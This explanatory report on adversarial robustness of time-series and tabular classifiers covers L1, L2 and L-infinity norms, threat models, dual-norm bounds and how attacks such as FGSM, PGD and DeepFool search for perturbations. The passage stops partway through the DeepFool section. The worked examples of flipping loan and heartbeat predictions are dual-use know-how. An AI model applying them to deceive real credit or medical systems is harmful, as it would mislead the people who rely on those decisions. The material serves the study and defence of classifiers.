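# Adversarial robustness of time-series and tabular classifiers under L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations

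## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what do the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, made deliberately to a classifier's input so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually after training on labeled examples. Most research on adversarial perturbations has dealt with photographs, but they also affect classifiers of time series and tables, the forms in which hospitals, factories and banks keep much of their data.

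A time series is an ordered list of numbers, one for each time step. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, gives a common medical example in which a model trains on electrocardiograms from healthy people and heart patients, then predicts whether a new trace shows disease. If a recorder samples a heartbeat 100 times, the model receives only those 100 voltages. A tabular classifier reads one row of a table, with a different feature in each column. In credit scoring, each row is an applicant, the columns include income and loan size, and the predicted label is repayment or default. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) covers three such models on peer-to-peer loan data: a logistic regression, a plain neural network and a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

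An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one per time step or feature, that is added to the original input x. The changed input x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it although its true label is still that of x. In practice, researchers seldom check that the true label is unchanged; they keep δ small and assume that it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is usually safe for a heartbeat recording, since a few microvolts of added noise do not change the patient's condition. It is less safe for a loan application. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of an applicant whose income rises slightly, which might leave the overall risk category unchanged. A large rise could make the applicant a better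 risk, and a classifier that changed its answer would then be right.

The idea of adversarial inputs is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks by following the model's gradient, which lists how fast its output changes with each input value. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied two image attacks to 85 public time-series datasets. Its examples include a heartbeat recording and a spectrograph of coffee beans, which a network classified correctly as Robusta but, after a slight change, as the more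 expensive Arabica.

### Threat models

Whether a classifier is robust depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, but the direction of the change still matters. Someone refused a loan benefits from changing the prediction from "default" to "repay", but not from the reverse.

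The literature classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers have the model's parameters and gradients, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey zone between them, which includes attackers who know the model's design but not its parameters. Few real fraudsters have a bank's model parameters, but researchers assume white-box access anyway because they want to test the worst case and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known. For some models, white-box access has to include more than parameters. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables and receives labelled example rows along with each new row to classify. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) assumes the attacker has those example rows too.

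Throughout this report, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, not its training data. The attacker is usually limited by a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) applies such a budget to a classifier of beam-loss signals from a particle accelerator. The attack could change each reading of each sensor channel by at most a fixed amount, within a short stretch of the recording. This was enough to flip the label from one alignment state to another, though it was a proof of concept on a single trace.

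Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This argument is stronger for a sensor trace than for a loan form. An intruder in the data feed could plausibly change every sensor reading slightly, but a loan applicant cannot do this to every column, and a form perturbed that way may not describe any possible applicant.

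### Three norms and a count

A norm turns the whole list δ into one number for its size. For a perturbation with d entries:

- L1 norm: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … , the sum of the absolute changes, or total deviation.
- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the straight-line distance between the original and the changed input.
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change to any time step or feature.

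For a series sampled at even intervals, the L1 norm of a perturbation is proportional to the area between the original and perturbed curves. The L-infinity norm is the half-width of the narrowest band centered on the original curve that contains the perturbed one. The L2 norm has no similarly simple interpretation on a plot. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that it measures overall distortion without limiting how that distortion is spread or how many entries change.

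Papers often also use the L0 count, the number of entries that differ. It is customarily called a norm, but it isn't strictly one, because doubling every change does not double the count as it does L1, L2 and L-infinity.

To compare the norms, suppose one attacker raises every step of a 100-step series by 0.1 and another raises a single step by 1. The table adds an intermediate case.

| Change to a 100-step series | L0 count | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
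|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 steps by 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One step by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An even shift of 0.1 across all 100 steps, a change of 0.2 to 25 steps, and a spike of 1 at a single step all have an L2 norm of 1, since 100 × 0.1², 25 × 0.2² and 1 × 1² each equal 1. The even shift is ten times as large as the spike in L1 and ten times smaller in L-infinity. An L2 budget of 1 therefore permits all three changes. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 permits the even shift but not the spike, and an L1 budget of 1 permits the spike but limits the even shift to 0.01 per step.

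How far apart can the norms drift? For any perturbation with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

L-infinity cannot exceed L2 because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest absolute change. L2 cannot exceed L1 because squaring the L1 sum gives all the squares plus cross-products, none of which is negative. L1 is at most √d times L2 by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the absolute changes and a list of ones. L2 is at most √d times L-infinity because each of the d changes is at most L-infinity in absolute value. Multiplying both sides by √d shows that √d times L2 is at most d times L-infinity.

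Some perturbations turn the inequalities in the chain into equalities. L-infinity, L2 and L1 are equal when exactly one entry is non-zero, as with the spike. L1, √d times L2 and d times L-infinity are equal when all entries have the same absolute size, as with the even shift, where 10 = √100 × 1 = 100 × 0.1. *Norm Inequality* (2022) gives a sharper version that replaces d with the number of non-zero entries. Equality holds in this version for the middle row of the table, where 5 = √25 × 1 = 25 × 0.2.

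Mathematicians call norms linked in this way equivalent. *Equivalence of vector norms*, a University of Texas at Austin course text, concludes that a vector small in one norm is small in all of them, up to a constant factor. This is correct but somewhat misleading here, because the constants grow with d. On a credit form with 20 columns, L1 can be at most about 4.5 times L2 and 20 times L-infinity. On a recording of 10,000 steps, the factors are 100 and 10,000. The choice of norm therefore matters less for a short table than for a long series. A fixed L-infinity budget also allows a larger L2 distance as the series gets longer. For example, a budget of 0.1 per step allows an L2 distance of 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000.

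Some software reports averages instead of sums, which removes part of this dependence on length. *Foolbox* (2017), a widely used attack library, originally measured the mean absolute change, which is the L1 norm divided by d, and the mean squared change, which is the squared L2 norm divided by d. Anyone comparing figures has to check which convention they use.

### What a budget of 0.1 means

All three norms are in the units of the data, so their values depend on how the data is scaled. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scaled pixels to the range 0 to 1, so turning a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off counts as a change of 1.0 rather than 255. *ECGadv* (2019), on attacks against a heartbeat classifier, notes that time-series measurements, unlike image pixels, have no built-in limits.

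The common substitute is z-normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a series and divides by its standard deviation. If a heartbeat trace has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts (the figures here and in the income example are invented), an L-infinity budget of 0.1 after z-normalisation lets an attacker move each reading by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.02 millivolts. For a patient with a weaker signal, whose standard deviation is 0.05 millivolts, the same budget allows 0.005 millivolts. In raw millivolts, a budget of 0.1 would be half a standard deviation for the first patient and two standard deviations for the second. Z-normalisation also makes L2 sizes easier to interpret. The squares of a z-normalised series sum to its number of steps, so a series of 100 steps has an L2 norm of 10, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 is a tenth of that size.

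Tabular data is usually min-max scaled, which maps the lowest value in a column to 0 and the highest to 1. If incomes in the training data run from 0 to 200,000 dollars, a change of 0.1 is 20,000 dollars. If the data also includes one applicant who earns 2 million dollars, the same 0.1 becomes 200,000 dollars, several times what most applicants earn. If the original column is z-normalised instead and has a standard deviation of 40,000 dollars, 0.1 is 4,000 dollars. When a paper reports robustness "at ε = 0.1" for this column, the 0.1 could be any of these three amounts.

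Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for all 85 of their datasets. They chose this value heuristically, following earlier work on images. In an image scaled from 0 to 1, 0.1 is a tenth of the distance from black to white, but in a time series it is a tenth of whatever unit the series uses.

### Two attack problems and two scores

With norm, budget and scaling fixed, an attacker can pose the task in two ways. A bounded attack takes the budget as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

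maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, y the true label, and the loss a number that grows as the model gives less probability to y. A minimum-norm attack fixes the result and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f mislabels x + δ.

The bounded form suits cases where something outside the model limits the attacker, such as a sensor's noise level. To find how close a given applicant is to the other decision, the minimum-norm form is a better fit. Papers sometimes mix the two. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define their attack as a minimum-norm problem but run it at a fixed budget, so their results apply to the bounded form.

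Neither problem can be solved with a formula for a deep network, so attack programs search for a perturbation step by step. Finding one that works proves the model is vulnerable at that size, but a failed search doesn't prove it is robust, since a better search might have succeeded.

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each input, so its results give robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose these perturbations have sizes 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.5 for five inputs, where 0 marks an input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε, which is 80% with no attack, 60% at 0.05, 40% at 0.1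 and 20% at 0.3. Attacks may miss the smallest perturbation, so these figures can overstate the model's robustness.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that researchers should publish this whole curve, because the curves of two models can cross, and the model that ranks higher at one budget may rank lower at another. Their evidence comes from image models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when the budget departed from the customary one. The argument does not depend on images, and it is stronger where no customary budget exists, as for most series and tables. In the 2026 credit-scoring study, the researchers tuned the strength of their attacks until the damage was meaningful but plausible. This is a fair way to compare defences, but it cannot show how much damage an attacker could do,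 because the tuning had already fixed the amount of damage.

The other common score, attack success rate, is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, but studies disagree on which inputs to count. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 heartbeats correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the study counts only the heartbeats that the model originally labeled correctly, and 55% if it counts all 1,000 and the 100 original errors remain errors. Carlini and colleagues mention a third convention that counts any change of label as a success, even one that corrects a mistake. Even when two studies use the same denominator, their rates are not comparable if the attackers differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models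 or objectives, because forcing one particular label is harder than causing any error, and the same percentage represents a different risk.

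## Why can a small total deviation change a prediction?

A perturbation changes a prediction when it shifts the model's scores enough to eliminate the margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score. The size needed depends on the margin and on how strongly the scores respond to each input. When the scores are linear in the inputs, a single formula gives the exact minimum size in every norm.

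### The smallest change to a linear score

A linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and predicts one class if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the score rises when feature or time step i rises by 1. The margin m is |f(x)|, the distance of the score from zero. Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, so the attacker needs this sum to reach m in the direction of zero. At exactly m the score sits on the boundary, and any further change flips the label.

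Under L1, each unit of total deviation moves the score by at most the largest absolute weight. The attacker reaches this maximum only by applying the whole deviation to the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the smallest total deviation that can change the prediction is m / max|wᵢ|.

Changing every feature by t gives the same L-infinity norm as changing only one by t, so the attacker does best to move each feature in the direction that reduces the margin. Together, these changes reduce the margin by t(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so the margin m reaches zero when t equals m divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

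For a linear classifier with weights w, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the change in the score from a perturbation δ to ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. An attacker reaches this limit by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The L2 size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is therefore the score's distance from the decision threshold divided by ‖w‖₂.

All three results have the same form:

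smallest ‖δ‖ = m / ‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the score (*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, 2021). *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula for all three norms and those between them, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes out the perturbation itself. For attacks limited to a budget ε, a lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the worst perturbation shifts the score by exactly ε‖w‖*, so the label flips once ε‖w‖* exceeds m.

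Suppose a loan classifier has four features with weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and an applicant's margin is 0.4.

| Norm | Divisor | Smallest size | Change to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 |
| L2 | 2.30 | 0.17 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 |
| L-infinity | 3.75 | 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 |

The attack in each row moves the score by 0.4, apart from rounding. The sizes are in different norms, so they can't be compared directly. The L-infinity attack has the smallest size, 0.11, but its total deviation is 0.43, more than twice that of the L1 attack. If the first feature is income, min-max scaled from a range of 0 to 200,000 dollars, the L1 attack changes income by 40,000 dollars and leaves the other features unchanged. The L-infinity attack changes income by about 21,000 dollars and each of the other three features by about a tenth of its range.

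Large weights alone do not make a classifier fragile. Multiplying every weight and the bias b by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so the distances to the decision boundary stay the same.

### Concentrated and spread sensitivity

Now suppose a series has 100 steps, each with a weight of 0.1, and the margin is still 0.4. The largest weight is 0.1, the L2 norm of the weights is 1 and their sum is 10. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is therefore 4 in L1, 0.4 in L2 and 0.04 in L-infinity. Because the weights are equal, the attacker can put the total change of 4 on one step or divide it into changes of 0.04 across all 100.

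A second classifier puts a weight of 1.0 on one step and ignores the other 99. The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of its weights all equal 1, so the smallest perturbation that flips the label is 0.4 under each norm. The total deviation needed is a tenth of what the first classifier required, provided it falls on the right step. However, an attacker who can move each reading by only 0.04 cannot flip this label.

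A small total deviation (L1 perturbation) can change a prediction mainly because the score is highly sensitive, relative to its margin, to one or a few inputs. When the sensitivity is spread over many inputs, the attacker needs a larger total change but only a small change to each one. The L2 distance is the same for both classifiers, 0.4. For d weights with an L2 norm of 1, going from one non-zero weight to an even spread multiplies the L1 distance by √d and divides the L-infinity distance by √d.

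People training a linear classifier can partly choose between these patterns. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) compared linear support vector machines (SVMs) trained with different penalties on their weights. Penalising the largest weight spreads sensitivity across features, and it gave far better security than the standard SVM against attackers who change few features. The standard SVM, which penalises the L2 norm, remained a good compromise against attackers who change many. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) addressed the opposite problem, L-infinity attacks, which can change every feature slightly. They placed a sparsifying step in front of a linear classifier of MNIST digits (28 × 28 images of handwritten numerals), which reduced the damage from these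 attacks.

Random noise is a poor guide to whether a small deviation can change a prediction. If noise moves each of the 100 readings up or down by 0.04 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the first classifier's score typically changes by 0.04, a tenth of its margin. An attacker who chooses the signs so that all the effects add up changes the score by 0.4, the full margin. Franceschi and colleagues show that for typical linear classifiers with d inputs, random L2 or L-infinity noise has to be larger than the adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √d to change the prediction. For a classifier that uses a single step, this gap disappears under L-infinity because there is only one effect, so nothing can cancel. Under L1, the gap for that classifier widens to order d because randomly placed deviation rarely falls on that step.

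### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, but close to a given x its score is nearly linear, and the gradient takes the place of w. The estimate becomes

smallest ‖δ‖ ≈ m / ‖∇m(x)‖*

where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the bounded version, in which an attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Since the gradient varies with x, a network's sensitivity may be concentrated for one heartbeat and spread out for another.

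The linear approximation fails when the slope changes before the perturbation reaches the boundary. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and moving one feature initially reduces it at a rate of 2, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.2. If the rate drops to 0.5 after the first 0.1 of movement, half the margin is left and removing it takes another 0.4, so the real distance in that direction is 0.5. If the slope steepens instead, the real distance is shorter than the estimate, so the estimate is neither a guaranteed minimum nor a guaranteed maximum. The approximation is least reliable for L1 attacks because they may move one input far from the point where the attacker measured the gradient. The gradient is useless for a decision tree because the output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and is flat everywhere else.

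Measurements seem to conflict on how soon real networks leave the linear range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked them with an L-infinity budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks built from linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear account.

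A linear estimate stays fairly accurate across many pieces if the slope changes little from one to the next, so the gradient result is the better guide to how much damage small attacks do. However, it covers only small attacks, with a budget of about 0.025 standard deviations of the data. The budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used would be four times as large on a z-normalised series.

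### The linear explanation and its critics

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, which researchers had first suspected came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so changes that small should not affect a classifier's prediction. But if a linear classifier takes an image with n values and its weights have an average absolute value of a, changing each value by ε can change the score by εan. This change in score grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

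"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the altered digits because the pixels in the original images are almost all black or white. The same one-step method, with the gradient in place of the weights, made a neural network of the time misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size added barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as one would expect if random effects cancel.

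Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing. They constructed classes of images on which linear models have no such weakness, although the images have just as many pixels. They also noted that perturbations that fool logistic regression look quite different from those that fool a deep network. They proposed instead that the class boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data.

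Time series have many such directions because neighbouring readings are usually almost equal. A classifier might put a weight of 10 on one reading and −10 on the next. The two contributions nearly cancel on ordinary recordings, so training does little to remove these weights. An attacker who raises one reading by 0.02 and lowers the other by 0.02 changes the score by 0.4, with a total deviation of only 0.04.

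The dual-norm formula covers this case. Tanay and Griffin dispute the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to make the dual norm large relative to the margin, and their counterexamples show that something about the data or the training has to contribute. The task can contribute too. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that when the averages of two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate must have low robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites evidence of adversarial examples that lie within the region the data occupy, so tilting away from the data is not the whole explanation either.

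### Are longer inputs easier to attack?

The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d. Before training, programmers usually set a network's weights at random, with a typical size that shrinks as 1/√d so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. The sizes of d such weights add up to a total proportional to √d.

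They also let the budget grow with the input, multiplying the L2 budget by √d and the L1 budget by d to keep the typical change per entry constant. This scaling is reasonable if a sensor's noise level sets the limit, but it combines two effects, which the following example separates. Every classifier in the table has a margin of 0.4, and the table lists the smallest perturbations that flip its label.

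| Classifier | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, every weight 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 steps, every weight 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 steps, every weight 0.001 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |

With weights of 0.01, which follow the 1/√d rule, the 10,000-step series is ten times easier to attack in L-infinity than the 100-step series, equally easy in L2 and ten times harder in L1. If the attacker can change each step by up to 0.01, the matching L1 and L2 budgets for 100 steps are 1 and 0.1, and the attack fails in all three norms. For 10,000 steps, those budgets are 100 and 1, and the attack succeeds in all three. The L1 and L2 attacks succeed only because their budgets grew.

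Even then, length may not matter, as with the classifier whose weights are 0.001. If its 10,000 steps are the original 100 readings, each repeated 100 times, and it averages the repeats, it makes the same predictions as the 100-step classifier. An attacker who can change each step by up to 0.01 fails against both.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether trained networks learn to average in this way. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with √d and vulnerability rose, although the larger images contained no new information. Adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy had fallen somewhat by then. Their proofs apply to networks before training and do not cover residual networks, a common design in which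 some connections skip layers.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, reached a compatible result with enlarged MNIST digits. They proved that turning each pixel into a block of b × b copies multiplies the best achievable L2 robustness by exactly b, just as it multiplies the L2 size of the image. Ordinary classifiers fell short of this and became easier to fool. Adversarially trained classifiers came close, tolerating about twice the L2 perturbation each time the side length doubled. The researchers also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable at almost the same dimension, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the images.

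Copying pixels to enlarge images is an artificial test, since real high-resolution images contain extra detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks. They conclude that attacks become easier as dimension increases, but they measure the mean squared change per value, which makes attacks on long inputs look easier, just as a budget that grows with length does. Multiplying this measure by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total L2 distance. For one network with adversarial training, tested on photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell thirtyfold between the smallest and largest size, while the L2 distance rose from about 2.9 to 3.2. The L2 distance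 rose for all 16 combinations of network and defence on that dataset.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but very small images were also fragile under most of the attacks it tried. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites theoretical work in which the amount of training data needed for robust classification rises in proportion to dimension, which could make long inputs less robust whatever the perturbation budget. According to a geometric argument that Shafahi and colleagues helped develop, if a class spreads widely through a high-dimensional space, almost all of its members must lie near a boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy such tiny volumes that this argument gives no meaningful guarantee for them.

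For time series, the effect of length therefore depends on why one input is longer than another. Sampling the same heartbeat ten times as often mostly repeats information, as the copied pixels do, whereas recording for ten times as long adds new beats. If short series resist attack at a fixed budget per step, this may simply be because the budget allows a smaller total change.

### Predictive but fragile features

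Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces large sensitivities because they improve accuracy. They define a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst perturbation within the budget. Some features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training rewards a model for using them because it rewards only accuracy.

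In their main experiment, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled throughout. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. Small traces of robust features could have helped when the classes were random, so the researchers also tried choosing the new classes by a fixed rule that made all the robust features point to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

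When two classes follow bell curves with the same spread and the columns are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each column by its class average divided by its variance. A column that averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A second column that averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20. The two columns are equally predictive, but changing the second by one unit moves the classifier's score ten times as much, so an attacker with an L1 budget would use all of it on the second column.

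In a table, part of this fragility comes from the units. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes both weights 1. Rescaling does not help when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring readings in a time series are, because the direction with little variance then combines several inputs. Ilyas and colleagues show that, for a given total variance, vulnerability in their model is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. Most time series vary much more in some directions than in others, which suggests that they have many fragile features, but the experiments behind the theory used only images.

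Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how strange the fragile features are, since many are small patterns that occur together with the robust ones.

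The same perturbation often fools several models. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to fragile features that the models have in common, while *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to compression inside the network. A network that encodes more concepts than it has internal dimensions must let some of them overlap, so a small change to one also changes others. In synthetic tests, this overlap was enough to create adversarial examples, and models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies, because removing fragile features from the training data would not stop the remaining ones from overlapping inside the network.

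## How do attacks search for a perturbation under each norm?

The dual-norm formula directly gives the worst perturbation for a linear classifier. For a neural network, it holds only near the original input, so most attacks use it repeatedly. They compute the gradient, take the step that would be best if the network were linear, and compute the gradient again at the new point. The norm determines the shape of each step and how the attack corrects a step that exceeds the perturbation budget.

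### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the linear approximation, g takes the place of a linear classifier's weights, so the step that raises the loss most within a budget ε follows the same pattern as before. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the best step for each norm:

- L-infinity: δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), so every entry moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.
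- L2: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, so each entry moves in proportion to its gradient.
- L1: the entry with the largest absolute gradient moves by ε and the others stay put.

The table applies all three to the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), whose L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 9, 5 and 4.

| Norm | Budget | Step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.16, −0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 1.0 |
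| L1 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 |

The L-infinity step has an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4, which are the budgets of the L2 and L1 attackers. Both attackers could therefore take that step, but each has a better one within its budget.

Taking the L-infinity step once gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits. It needs only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. To force a particular label, the attacker steps against the gradient of the loss for that label.

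Some published L1 attacks do not take the best L1 step. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compared its L1 attack with a fast gradient method that divides the whole gradient by its L1 norm. In the example above, that step would raise the loss by about 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the best step, so the baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient used for a single large step may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps using the sign of the gradient and clips the result after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. In the paper's experiments, each step changed a pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack took ten steps when ε was 8.

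Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends the idea to any norm:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of a chosen size in the best direction for the norm.
4. If the total perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest one that does not. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

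BIM and PGD differ mainly in where they start. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of an attack library, describes BIM as PGD under L-infinity without a random start. Random starts help because following the gradient from the original input may lead to a poor local maximum of the loss, and an attacker who repeats the search from several starting points can keep the best result.

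Suppose the perturbation has grown to (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1), which has an L-infinity norm of 0.5, an L2 norm of 0.6 and an L1 norm of 1. The projection depends on which norm the attack uses.

| Norm | Budget | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.2 | Clip every entry to between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.3 | Multiply every entry by 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.25, −0.15, 0.05, 0.05 |
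| L1 | 0.4 | Move every entry 0.2 towards zero, stopping at zero | 0.3, −0.1, 0, 0 |

The L1 operation is known as soft-thresholding. The program finds the amount of shrinkage that makes the total exactly ε. Here the shrinkage is 0.2, because (0.5 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4. Multiplying every entry by 0.4 would also satisfy the budget, but the result would be farther from the unprojected point, at an L2 distance of 0.36 compared with 0.32 for soft-thresholding. Soft-thresholding also sets small changes to exactly zero, which is one reason L1 attacks tend to alter few entries.

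The best L1 step moves only one entry at a time, which is a problem in practice. On a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values, 100 steps would alter at most 100 of them. SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, instead moves a fixed share of the entries at each step, all by the same amount. By default, these are the 1% with the largest gradients.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed PGD as a "universal first-order adversary", the strongest attack that relies on local gradients alone. PGD can fail badly with a fixed step size and the usual loss, though the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still called it the strongest white-box attack.

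### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD tests whether a model fails within a budget. To find how far an input lies from the decision boundary, an attacker can use DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built on the exact solution for a linear classifier with two classes:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

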